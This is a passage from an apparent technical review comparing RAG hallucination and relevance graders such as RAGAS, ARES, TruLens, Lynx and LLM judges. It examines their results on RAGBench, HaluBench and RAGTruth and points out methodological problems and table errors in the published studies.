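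The differences in tau are also smaller than they look. Nine systems make 36 pairs, and each pair in the wrong order lowers tau by 0.056. On context relevance, ARES misordered an average of 1.3 pairs per dataset, RAGAS 2.3 and the GPT-3.5 judge 3.2.

RAGAS also had some disadvantages. The researchers applied PPI with 300 human labels to ARES and the GPT-3.5 judge, but not to RAGAS. The judge's prompt included worked examples for each type of task, while RAGAS used its standard prompts. The judge had a disadvantage too, because its instructions were not to explain its verdicts.

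A more serious problem is that the graders used different definitions of "answer relevance". One of the paper's examples asks where a murderer in a film lived before his crimes. The answer given, Los Angeles, is where he goes afterwards, and it is labeled not relevant. RAGAS's answer relevance score is designed to ignore whether an answer is correct, so it would tend to pass this one. The GPT-3.5 judge, however, was prompted to consider whether the answer gave "only correct information from the document". This part of the test therefore penalized RAGAS for not measuring correctness, which its relevance score was never meant to measure.

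The researchers also ranked ten real RAG systems on three of the datasets. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, so this also tests correctness. RAGAS and the GPT-3.5 judge tied on context relevance, with an average tau of 0.76, and were nearly level on answer relevance (0.84 and 0.85). ARES again did better on both, with 0.91 and 0.99.

### Ranking systems and classifying answers

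RAGAS was right about only 23.3% of passages, yet it ranked the imitation systems slightly better than a judge that was right about 74.5%. This is possible because the RAGAS context relevance score is a fraction of sentences, which can be low even for a perfectly good passage. Suppose relevant passages score about 0.25 and irrelevant ones about 0.05:

| Share of relevant passages | System's average score | Accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5 | Accuracy with a cut-off of 0.15 |
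|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.19 | 30% | 100% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 20% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.23 | 10% | 100% |

The average scores put the three systems in the right order. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, every passage fails, so accuracy is lowest for the best system. Saad-Falcon and colleagues do not explain how they converted RAGAS's fractions into yes-or-no answers. A grader that always answered "no" would have scored about 20% on their data, so the 23.3% most likely came from a cut-off that was far too high.

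The fraction isn't ideal for ranking systems either. In *RAGBench*, Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024) had GPT-4 mark the relevant sentences in items from ARES's imitation systems on four of the datasets. Ranking the systems by the average fraction of relevant sentences gave a mean tau of 0.86. Counting a context as relevant if it had at least one relevant sentence raised the mean tau to 0.97. Both rankings used the same GPT-4 labels, so the difference comes from using the fraction, which gives longer passages lower scores.

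Trained graders can also rank systems well even when they misjudge most individual answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a grader on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and used it to grade answer relevance on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The grader was right only 22.6% of the time, yet ARES ranked the nine systems with a tau of 0.83.

The researchers credit PPI with fixing such cases. PPI can correct the level of the scores, but it is less clear how it would improve the ranking. If all nine systems share one set of 300 labels, the formula subtracts the same amount from each score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Yet adding PPI raised tau for at least one quality on every dataset. The paper doesn't explain why, though the labelled set may have varied between systems.

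A developer choosing between two retrievers can use a grader that only ranks systems well, if the two systems differ enough. ARES's confidence intervals for the real systems were 6 to 7 points wide on average, so they would often overlap for systems 2.5 points apart. To block bad answers before users see them, the developer needs a grader that judges single answers correctly.

### ARES on faithfulness

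The ARES paper did not compare ARES with RAGAS or the GPT-3.5 judge on faithfulness. The six datasets had no human-labelled hallucinated answers, so the researchers used two parts of AIS, a collection of answers with human judgments of whether the source supports them. They tested only ARES on these parts, with 200 human labels for each.

| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 707 | 510 |
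| Truly faithful | 45.8% | 85.9% |
| ARES estimate | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy on single answers | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy of the better constant answer | 54.2% | 85.9% |

The estimated shares are within 2.5 points of the truth, but the accuracy figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that ARES can reliably tell faithful answers from hallucinated ones. On the news data, calling every answer faithful would have been more accurate than ARES. On the Wikipedia dialogues, ARES misjudged more than a third of the answers, and its estimate was still close because the errors largely canceled and PPI corrected the rest. The estimates are not especially impressive either, since 200 human labels alone would give an estimate within 2.5 points of the truth about half the time on the Wikipedia data.

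### RAGBench and the TRACe metrics

RAGBench has about 100,000 examples from 12 existing question-answering datasets, which cover material including medical abstracts, contracts, product manuals and financial reports. Friel and colleagues built it at Galileo, a company that develops a hallucination detector. For ten of the datasets, they discarded the original answers and had GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku write new ones (Claude alone for the contracts, which were too long for GPT-3.5). They wanted some of the answers to contain hallucinations, so they did not tell the models to stick to the context.

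They also defined four metrics called TRACe, for utilization, relevance, adherence and completeness. If R is the set of context sentences that are relevant to the question and U is the set that the answer uses, then

- relevance = |R| / all sentences in the context
- utilization = |U| / all sentences in the context
- completeness = |R ∩ U| / |R|
- adherence = yes if the context supports every part of the answer, otherwise no

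Suppose a visitor asks for the museum's Saturday hours. The page has ten sentences, one with the opening time and one with the closing time. The chatbot gives the closing time, omits the opening time, and adds that the café is on the ground floor. Relevance and utilization are both 2/10, but completeness is 1/2, because the answer used one relevant sentence and one irrelevant one. Adherence, another name for groundedness, is yes, since the page supports both claims.

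GPT-4 made the labels. It received the documents and the answer with every sentence numbered, and for each sentence of the answer it listed the context sentences that supported it. It also gave a verdict on the whole answer. When that verdict conflicted with the sentence labels, the researchers asked again, up to three times, and fewer than 2% of the examples still had a conflict. They treated a partly supported sentence as a hallucination. However, the prompt had a category for sentences that correctly state a "well-known fact", so GPT-4 may have counted some true claims as supported even though the context doesn't contain them.

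### RAGBench results

Friel and colleagues compared four graders, including a GPT-3.5 judge, RAGAS and a DeBERTa model. The GPT-3.5 judge used the same long prompt as the GPT-4 labeller, with no worked examples. RAGAS also ran on GPT-3.5. The DeBERTa model was trained on RAGBench's training data, which comes from the same 12 datasets as the test data and has labels from the same GPT-4 prompt.

The fourth grader was TruLens, an open-source package that TruEra developed and Snowflake now maintains. TruLens' *RAG Triad* lists its three main scores as context relevance, groundedness and answer relevance, which are much like those in the original RAGAS. One version of the groundedness score in the TruLens documentation splits the answer into sentences and uses a small model to check whether the source implies each one. This is also decompose-and-verify, but it keeps the original sentences, whereas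 RAGAS rewrites them as separate statements. In Galileo's tests, TruLens used GPT-3.5.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting hallucinated answers.

| Dataset | Subject | GPT-3.5 judge | RAGAS | TruLens | Trained DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | medical abstracts | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| CovidQA | medical papers | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
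| MS Marco | web search | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| ExpertQA | experts' questions | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| DelucionQA | car manual | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| EManual | TV manual | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| TechQA | IT support | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| FinQA | earnings reports | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| TAT-QA | financial reports | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
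| CUAD | contracts | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

RAGAS beat the direct judge on ten datasets, tied on one and lost on one. But all three untrained graders were close to chance, with no score above 0.70, while the trained model averaged 0.79.

Friel and colleagues put the hallucination rate at about 1% for CUAD, FinQA and TAT-QA. CUAD's test set has 508 answers, so only about five would be hallucinated, and moving one of them from the bottom of a grader's ranking to the top would change its AUROC by 0.2. TruLens's AUROC of 0.40 on CUAD's contracts may therefore be mostly due to chance.

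### A shorter prompt reverses the result

*Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024), from the same team, describes another trained DeBERTa grader. It uses the same 12 source datasets, again with GPT-4 labels and answers mostly from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. This time the GPT-3.5 judge only had to answer yes or no to whether the context supported the answer. The judge's overall AUROC was 0.66, against 0.61 for RAGAS and 0.56 for TruLens, and it beat RAGAS in all five subject areas.

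RAGAS scored about the same in both papers, so the winner changed because the judge's score did. The most obvious difference is the prompt, which in RAGBench asked GPT-3.5 to explain which documents were relevant, list sentence numbers, assess each sentence separately and return everything in a strict format. GPT-4 could do this well enough to serve as the labeller, but it was probably too hard for the weaker model.

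The AUROC also understates what a simple yes-or-no judge could do, because many pairs of answers receive tied scores and the AUROC equals the balanced accuracy. RAGAS returns a fraction, which can separate answers more finely. Belyi and colleagues also tested ChainPoll, which asks GPT-3.5 to reason step by step and combines several replies. It reached 0.74 without any training, against 0.80 for Luna. The simple judge's score is further from ChainPoll's than from RAGAS's, so whether direct judges beat RAGAS depends heavily on which direct judge the researchers used.

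Luna avoids the averaging problem in RAGAS. It estimates the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer is supported, and uses the lowest probability as the score for the whole answer. Adding supported facts about the café therefore cannot make up for an invented lunch hour.

Belyi and colleagues also used RAGTruth, a set of about 18,000 answers that human experts labelled. On its question-answering part, with hallucinated answers as the target class, the results in percent were:

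| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 judge | 18.8 | 84.4 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4 judge | 33.2 | 90.6 | 45.6 |
| RAGAS on GPT-3.5 | 31.2 | 41.9 | 35.7 |
| TruLens on GPT-3.5 | 22.8 | 92.5 | 36.6 |
| Luna | 37.8 | 80.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | 61.6 | 76.3 | 68.2 |

Here RAGAS scores above the GPT-3.5 judge, which uses the same model, and below the GPT-4 judge. (GPT-4's published F1 is slightly off, since its precision and recall give 48.6.) RAGAS missed more than half of the hallucinations, while the GPT-3.5 judge caught most of them but was wrong on four of every five answers it flagged. The researchers tuned the cut-offs for RAGAS, TruLens and Luna for the best F1 over all of RAGTruth's tasks, but a judge that answers only yes or no has no cut-off to tune. Over all the tasks, which also include summaries and texts written from data, RAGAS and the GPT-3.5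 judge had almost equal F1 scores, at 52.0 and 52.9.

### Labels made by GPT-4

A score on RAGBench measures agreement with GPT-4. If GPT-4 misreads a table and labels a correct sum unsupported, a grader that accepts the sum loses points. The trained DeBERTa has an advantage because it learned from thousands of GPT-4's labels, including the mistakes and arbitrary conventions. For instance, it learned that sentences like "The manual doesn't mention this" count as supported, whereas RAGAS was not trained on these labels. Part of the gap between 0.79 and 0.60 must come from this, but the AUROC alone cannot show how much. Luna's lead over RAGAS on the human labels of RAGTruth is better evidence that training helps, though its lead over a GPT-4 judge is smaller.

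Friel and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human labels on DelucionQA, a set of questions about a Jeep manual, and reported 93% agreement on whole answers. An appendix shows that agreement was only 76% before they removed some of the answers. The human annotators had marked each sentence as supported by the manual, in conflict with it, or neither. The researchers dropped every answer with a "neither" sentence because many of these sentences were harmless filler, such as "Here are the steps", or statements that the manual lacked some information. But "neither" also covers invented details that the source does not contradict, like the museum's lunch hour, so the filter removed a common type of hallucination from the check.

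The 93% agreement is also less impressive because the humans labelled most of the answers grounded. Combined with the reported F1 of 0.96, it implies that GPT-4 and the humans both labelled roughly 84% of the remaining answers grounded, so a labeller that called every answer grounded would have agreed with the humans at least that often.

Later researchers sometimes overlook where RAGBench's labels came from. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a detector on RAGBench's version of DelucionQA and describes the dataset's labels as human. The original DelucionQA does have human labels, but RAGBench's version has new answers labeled by GPT-4.

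### Trained graders outside their domain

RAGBench's DeBERTa was trained on examples from all 12 datasets, so its scores don't show how well it would do on a new kind of document. Belyi and colleagues tested this kind of generalization by training a version of Luna on only some of the general-knowledge and medical data.

| Subject | Luna, all subjects | Luna, new subject | ChainPoll | RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
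| Customer support | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Finance | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Legal | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The restricted version did about as well as the full one on support questions and contracts. On finance, where many answers require arithmetic on tables, it lost most of its advantage over RAGAS and fell ten points behind ChainPoll. The restricted version's training data contained no tables, according to the paper.

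ARES's graders also worked after some changes of subject but failed after larger ones. Graders trained on English questions from Natural Questions ranked systems with a tau of only 0.33 in other languages and 0.28 on computer code. Training new graders for each domain fixes this but requires new passages and labels. With 100 human labels, ARES's tau for context relevance on Natural Questions was 0.44, and it took 300 to reach 0.89. GPT-4 labels were cheaper, but 500 of them gave a tau of 0.78.

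*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared ARES, RAGAS and TruLens with human preferences on 280 pairs of answers from ten domains. The best ARES metric had a correlation of 0.18 with the annotators' overall preferences, lower than the 0.35 for both TruLens and the word-overlap metric BLEU. The best RAGAS metric reached 0.48, but it measured embedding similarity to a reference answer, and ARES does not use reference answers. Preferences depend on completeness as well as correctness, so these correlations are weak evidence of how well each metric detects hallucinations.

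Other trained detectors use a language model's internal activations instead of its text. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of those it tested beat chance outside their training data. Direct judges need no training examples and have improved with each new underlying model since GPT-3.5. By May 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reported that a direct judge often rivalled detectors trained on labels.

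## HaluBench: the comparison in which RAGAS did worse than direct judges

In the tests on GPT-3.5, RAGAS sometimes did better than the direct judge and sometimes worse. The claim that metrics like RAGAS do poorly comes from a comparison that included much stronger judges. In July 2024 Ravi and colleagues released HaluBench, on which GPT-4o, prompted as a direct judge, got 86.5% of the verdicts right and RAGAS got 66.9%. HaluBench has about 15,000 items, so chance can't explain a gap of almost 20 points. But another direct judge in the same table did worse than RAGAS, and RAGAS may have run on a weaker model than GPT-4o.

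### How the researchers built HaluBench

Each item has a question, a context, an answer and a label, faithful or hallucinated. The researchers took the material from six existing datasets.

| Dataset | Material | Items | Hallucinated | Source of the hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Wikipedia | 10,000 | about half | ChatGPT, on request |
| RAGTruth | answers by several language models | 900 | 160 | the models' own mistakes |
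| FinanceBench | company accounts | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o, on request |
| DROP | paragraphs that call for reasoning | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o, on request |
| CovidQA | scientific articles on COVID-19 | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o, on request |
| PubMedQA | medical abstracts | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o, on request |

The last four datasets had no unfaithful answers, so the researchers made some. In each dataset, they kept 500 accepted answers unchanged and had GPT-4o alter another 500. They gave GPT-4o the question, the accepted answer and the evidence, and asked how to change the answer "subtly such that it would be wrong". The new answer had to look valid until somebody checked it against the evidence.

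One DROP item is about an American football game between the Rams and the Kansas City Chiefs. According to the context, the Chiefs' kicker scored from 42 yards and the Rams' kicker from 41. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the altered answer is "Rams". To catch this one-word error, a grader has to find both kicks in a long paragraph and compare the distances.

Expert annotators checked 50 items from each of the four datasets. They agreed with the labels on 92% of the DROP items, 90% for FinanceBench, and 96% for both CovidQA and PubMedQA, which leaves 13 disputed labels out of 200. The researchers then labelled all the FinanceBench items by hand and used those labels instead. If the sample is typical, about 160 of the 3,000 items in the other three datasets still have doubtful labels, which could lower a good grader's score by a few points but not by twenty.

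One of the hallucination examples printed in the table looks faithful to its context. The context says that the CDC, the US public health agency, "developed an rRT-PCR test to diagnose COVID-19", the question asks which kind of test can diagnose COVID-19, and the answer is "rRT-PCR test". Somebody may have pasted the original answer into the table by mistake, or GPT-4o's alteration may have failed. Goh and colleagues later found label errors in the same data.

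HaluEval supplies two thirds of the items, and the check on 200 items did not cover it. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gave ChatGPT a question, a passage and the right answer, and asked for a plausible wrong answer. ChatGPT wrote two versions in different ways, then picked the one that seemed more convincing. In one item, the right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

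ChatGPT could go wrong in any of four ways: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, reasoning badly, or being too general or too specific. The context can still fully support an answer that is too general. For example, if a passage says a building is in New York City and the question asks for the city, "It is in the United States" is a poor answer, but the passage supports it. It is faithful under Ravi and colleagues' definition, but HaluEval would still label it a hallucination.

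The paper's opening example, a HaluEval item that Lynx flagged but GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet both passed, has this problem. Ravi and colleagues explain that the answer makes a correct statement but doesn't fit the document and the question. A grader that checks only for support could reasonably pass it. Items like this lower the scores of both RAGAS and the direct judges, because the judges' prompt was also only about support.

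HaluEval's hallucinated answers also tend to be longer than its correct ones, a pattern that *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found both there and in hallucinated answers generally. On three other question-answering datasets, answer length alone separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.67 for one model's answers and 0.69 for another's. In building HaluEval, Li and colleagues allowed ChatGPT about five more words than the correct answer, so a one-word correct answer could be paired with a six-word false one. A grader trained on HaluEval could learn to rely on length, but Lynx was not trained on it, and the untrained judges had no labelled examples from which to learn that longer answers were usually false.

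Only about 2% of the hallucinated answers in HaluBench, the 160 from RAGTruth, were produced by models answering normally. The rest were made false on purpose, usually by changing the main fact in a short answer. The museum chatbot's invented lunch hour, one false detail among four supported ones, is more like the RAGTruth hallucinations.

### The judge prompt

All the direct judges got the same prompt, with no worked examples. It instructed them not to treat the question as background information, so a claim that appeared only in the question counted as unsupported. They had to return their reasoning and a PASS or FAIL verdict in JSON.

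A model could fail this test by answering in the wrong format. Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta, scored 3.3% overall, compared with about 50% for a coin flip. Ravi and colleagues explain that it did not produce JSON or follow the requested structure. After fine-tuning, the same model scored 77.8%. The original model's low score is therefore almost no evidence of whether it could recognize a hallucination.

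GPT-3.5's score is also suspicious, because the model seems to have gained nothing from the passage with the right answer. It got 62.2% on the HaluEval items with that passage in its prompt. A year earlier, Li and colleagues had measured 62.6% for ChatGPT on the same kind of item without the relevant knowledge, and had found that models did better when they received it. The prompt may be part of the reason, since the long prompt in RAGBench had also lowered a GPT-3.5 judge's performance.

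### How Lynx learned the task

The researchers made two sizes of Lynx by fine-tuning the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They took 2,400 training examples in equal numbers from RAGTruth, DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA, and altered half of the answers from each dataset. They used another 800 examples for validation. They trained Lynx with the same prompt that they later used to test every judge.

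When GPT-4o wrote the justification for an altered answer, it was given the accepted answer and a note of what had changed, and had to explain the error without mentioning either. With this information, it could write better explanations than it would as a judge. This may be how Lynx outperformed GPT-4o after being trained on them.

Lynx improved most on the kind of error it had trained on. Compared with the untuned Llama 3 70B, it gained 17 points on DROP, 12.5 on CovidQA, 8.7 on FinanceBench and 7.8 on PubMedQA. FinanceBench was not in the training data, but GPT-4o had altered its answers with the same prompt used for training examples. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written the false answers by another method, Lynx gained 1.4 points. On RAGTruth, which contains naturally occurring errors, it did 3.6 points worse than the untuned model, even though a quarter of its training examples came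 from that dataset. A version trained with 2,000 more RAGTruth examples scored 85.8% there, up from 80.2%.

### The results

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The columns between Lynx and RAGAS show direct judges, and GPT-3.5 is also a direct judge. The last column shows the score of a grader that passes every answer, calculated from the share of faithful answers in each dataset.

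| Dataset | Lynx 70B | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | RAGAS faithfulness | GPT-3.5 | Always PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88.4 | 87.9 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 70.6 | 62.2 | about 50 |
| RAGTruth | 80.2 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 80.0 | 77.7 | 75.8 | 50.7 | 82.2 |
| FinanceBench | 81.4 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 72.7 | 55.0 | 56.3 | 59.5 | 60.9 | 50 |
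| DROP | 86.4 | 84.3 | 84.8 | 69.4 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 50 |
| CovidQA | 97.5 | 95.0 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 50 |
| PubMedQA | 90.4 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 82.6 | 70.7 | 77.9 | 67.7 | 62.8 | 50 |
| Overall | 87.4 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 80.1 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 66.9 | 58.7 | about 55 |

GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B each beat RAGAS on all six datasets. GPT-4o's lead ranged from 8.5 points on RAGTruth to 25.8 on FinanceBench. RAGAS was the only heuristic metric tested, so the results don't cover word overlap or embedding similarity.

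The small judges, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, scored much closer to RAGAS. All three averaged about 65% on the four datasets that GPT-4o had altered. The small judges scored higher than RAGAS overall because they did better on HaluEval and, to a lesser extent, RAGTruth.

The overall score is roughly the unweighted average of the six dataset scores, so the 900 RAGTruth items count as much as the 10,000 from HaluEval. Weighting each item equally would give about 87% for GPT-4o, 75% for Mistral 7B and 70% for RAGAS, and would not change their order.

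### Which model ran RAGAS?

RAGAS beat the GPT-3.5 judge by 8.2 points overall and on five of the six datasets. From this comparison alone, decomposition would seem to work better than direct judging, as Es and colleagues had found on WikiEval.

Ravi and colleagues do not name the model that ran RAGAS's prompts, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The choice of model affects scores more than anything else in the table. With the same prompt, the direct judge scores 27.8 points higher using GPT-4o than using GPT-3.5, and RAGAS scores between the two.

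| If RAGAS ran on | Direct judge on that model | RAGAS | Apparent effect of using RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.7% | 66.9% | +8.2 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.0% | 66.9% | −18.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 66.9% | −19.6 points |

The results suggest that RAGAS was run on a weak model. When an answer is a single word, as in the football example, RAGAS has little to split. It turns "Rams" into a full statement and checks whether the context supports it, which is almost the same task that the direct judge has. The two methods should therefore get similar scores if they use the same model. On DROP, RAGAS scored 59.6%, close to the GPT-3.5 judge's 57.2% and far below GPT-4o's 84.3%.

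Missing scores may also explain the result. Goh and colleagues ran RAGAS on some of the same data and found that it sometimes returned no score. If this comparison counted blanks as errors, RAGAS could have done badly on short answers regardless of which model it used.

In a later test, *Deepchecks* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2026) used the same model, GPT-4o, to run RAGAS faithfulness and the ready-made faithfulness grader from LangSmith, a commercial tool for testing language-model applications. The figures are AUROCs for distinguishing grounded from ungrounded answers.

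| Data | Answers | RAGAS on GPT-4o | LangSmith on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, a collection of 11 hand-labelled datasets | 1,100 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD, with errors written by GPT-4 | 124 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

RAGAS was slightly ahead of LangSmith on the two larger sets and well ahead on the small one. If decomposition lowered scores by 20 points on any model, RAGAS should have lost here. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells a rival grader that came first on all three sets, but they had no obvious reason to favor either RAGAS or LangSmith. The test is weaker because they give few details of LangSmith's prompt. If LangSmith returns only a yes or a no, tied scores would lower its AUROC.

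Gerner and colleagues also ran a broader test, in which a good answer had to be both correct and faithful. They measured each package's accuracy using the combination of its metrics that gave the best result. LangSmith had the highest accuracy on all five datasets, with 84% against 59% on HAGRID. Some of the bad answers were faithful but irrelevant, so this is a different task from detecting hallucinations. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, also requires a cut-off.

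### The cut-off at 0.5

The RAGAS score is the share of an answer's statements that are supported. To turn it into a yes-or-no label, the researchers treated any score below 0.5 as a hallucination and everything else as faithful, so RAGAS could flag an answer only if more than half of its statements were unsupported.

| Statements in the answer | Failures needed for a flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
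| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 |

The museum answer with the invented lunch hour scores 0.8 and passes, but its correct label is "hallucinated", so RAGAS would get it wrong even if it checked every claim correctly. The direct judges were told to fail any answer that added anything to the document, which matched the labels, whereas RAGAS in effect failed only answers that were mostly unsupported.

How much the cut-off hurt RAGAS depends on the length of the answers. An answer that yields one statement can score only 0 or 1, so every cut-off in between gives the same verdict. Many DROP and FinanceBench answers are a name or a number, so the cut-off probably explains little of RAGAS's poor results there. A more likely cause is the reasoning these datasets require. One FinanceBench question asks for PepsiCo's fixed asset turnover, which is revenue divided by the average value of property and equipment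 over two years. The accounts don't state this ratio, so a model that has to decide whether a figure "can be directly inferred" from them may reject the correct one.

The cut-off matters more for long answers, such as those in RAGTruth, but it doesn't explain all of RAGAS's errors there either. A score of 75.8% on 900 answers means about 218 errors. Only 160 answers were hallucinated, so even if RAGAS missed every one of them, at least 58 errors were false alarms on faithful answers. RAGAS had judged more than half of the statements in each of those faithful answers unsupported. A higher cut-off would have caught more hallucinations, but it would still have flagged these answers and added more false alarms.

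Ravi and colleagues didn't report an AUROC for RAGAS or choose its cut-off on a separate set of labelled answers, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from RAGAS's scores and how much from the cut-off. Belyi and colleagues did use a separate labelled set to choose the cut-off in their tests of Luna.

### Why RAGTruth accuracy is hard to interpret

RAGTruth is the most realistic part of HaluBench, but only 17.8% of its answers are hallucinated. A grader that always replies PASS therefore gets 740 of 900 right, or 82.2%, which is more than RAGAS (75.8%) or Lynx 70B (80.2%). GPT-4 Turbo, the best grader in the table above, got 85.0%, only about 25 more correct verdicts than always replying PASS.

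A grader that scores below 82.2% can still be useful, because the score doesn't show which kinds of errors it made. RAGAS's 218 errors could be 160 misses and 58 false alarms, which would mean it caught no hallucinations and had a balanced accuracy of 46%. They could also all be false alarms, which would mean it caught every hallucination and had a balanced accuracy of 85%.

The GPT-4 judge that Belyi and colleagues tested on RAGTruth's questions caught nine in ten hallucinations, but two thirds of the answers it flagged were false alarms. If 160 of 900 answers were hallucinated, its accuracy would be about 66%, far below the 82% from labeling every answer as free of hallucination. A developer who sends suspicious answers to a human reviewer might still prefer the GPT-4 judge because it misses few hallucinations.

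At the same base rate, the precision and recall of RAGAS on GPT-3.5 in that study give an accuracy of about 73%, close to the 75.8% on HaluBench. This is weak evidence that RAGAS also ran on GPT-3.5 for HaluBench, because quite different mixtures of misses and false alarms can produce the same accuracy.

### Mistakes in the published table

The paper's table also includes two Claude models, but their rows look wrong. The row for Claude 3 Haiku repeats three figures from the row for Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger model. Sonnet's figures for DROP and CovidQA, 84.3% and 95.0%, are also identical to GPT-4o's. This many matches suggest a copying error rather than a coincidence.

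Patronus AI, the company behind Lynx, later published other figures that don't resolve this. *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model* has a similar table with a single Claude row, now labelled Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that lists 69.7% for DROP and 70.8% for CovidQA. The six scores in that row average 76.4%, but the overall figure is listed as 83.7%. The *Lynx 2.0 Guide* lists 81.8% for DROP and 88.2% for CovidQA for the same model. None of the Claude results is a safe basis for comparing judges with RAGAS.

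A few other overall scores don't match the averages of their rows. RAGAS's six scores average 68.0%, not the published 66.9%, and GPT-4 Turbo's average 85.4%, not 85.0%. The RAGAS row is the same in the paper and in the company's later copy. With the corrected average, RAGAS would be 1.4 points behind Mistral 7B's published score instead of 2.5, but its rank would not change.

### Later judges and the end of Lynx

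Strong direct judges beat RAGAS as Ravi and colleagues configured it, and the errors in the table are too small to change that. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper judge and the default model in RAGAS version 0.2, also beat it. In the Patronus AI guide, GPT-4o mini averaged 83% on five HaluBench datasets (the guide leaves out HaluEval), while RAGAS averaged 67.5% on the same five in the paper. A developer in 2024 who wanted a verdict on short answers would have done better to ask GPT-4o mini directly than to use RAGAS with this setup and a cut-off of 0.5. The HaluBench results don't show whether RAGAS would have closed the gap if it had run on GPT-4o mini.

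In the guide, GPT-4o mini scored 81.9% on RAGTruth and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.8%. Both scores are within a point of what a judge would get by always replying PASS, so they are no more impressive than the earlier ones.

Patronus had a commercial interest in these results. Its chief executive, Anand Kannappan, is one of the paper's five authors, and he told VentureBeat at the launch that the company planned to "monetize Lynx" through paid access and custom integrations. The company also advertised an 8.3-point lead over GPT-4 in detecting medical errors. That is Lynx's lead over GPT-4o on PubMedQA, one of the datasets Lynx had trained on. On CovidQA, the other medical dataset, the lead was 2.5 points. Patronus's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with Lynx's 0.9-point lead over GPT-4o. It matters less for the gap between GPT-4o and RAGAS, since Patronus was selling neither.

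The company's claims for Lynx 2.0, an 8-billion-parameter successor, need similar care. Patronus reported that it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HaluBench by 2.2%, averaged over eight datasets, three of them new. Claude was ahead by 4.9 points on DROP and 10.3 points on FinanceBench. Lynx 2.0 also did worse than the previous 8B version on four of the five original datasets in the guide. Most of its average gain over that version came from SQuAD, one of the new datasets, where the score rose from 76.8% to 98.6%.

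Patronus has since retired Lynx as a product and closed its evaluation platform, according to the company's page on the paper by Ravi and colleagues. The company now makes training data and simulated environments for AI developers.

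## Cleanlab's benchmarks: RAGAS and direct judging run on the same model

In September 2024 Goh and colleagues compared RAGAS with a direct judge on four of the HaluBench datasets, running both on gpt-4o-mini. Using the same model removes the biggest doubt about the HaluBench results, where RAGAS may have run on a weaker model than the judges that outperformed it. RAGAS did much better than the judge on one dataset, much worse on another, and close to the same on the other two. Cleanlab published the study, and its own product came first on all four datasets.

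### The methods

The researchers call their direct judge "self-evaluation". The model explains its reasoning and then rates its confidence in the answer from 1 to 5. G-Eval also grades the answer as a whole, but the model first expands a short criterion, here factual correctness, into a list of steps to follow.

DeepEval, the evaluation package that includes G-Eval, also has a hallucination metric. It measures how much the answer contradicts the context, so it can miss claims that the context merely fails to support. For example, the museum's old web page didn't mention lunch, so the invented lunch hour doesn't contradict it. DeepEval's separate faithfulness metric also looks for contradictions, and *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports an extreme case. Answers that a model wrote without any documents scored 0.978, because there was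 no context to contradict, while answers based on retrieved documents scored about 0.90.

Goh and colleagues ran two RAGAS metrics, faithfulness and answer relevancy. They also tried a third, context utilization, and found it ineffective. After RAGAS repeatedly failed to return scores, they made a repaired version called RAGAS++, which used gpt-4o-mini throughout and added a full stop to any answer that lacked one.

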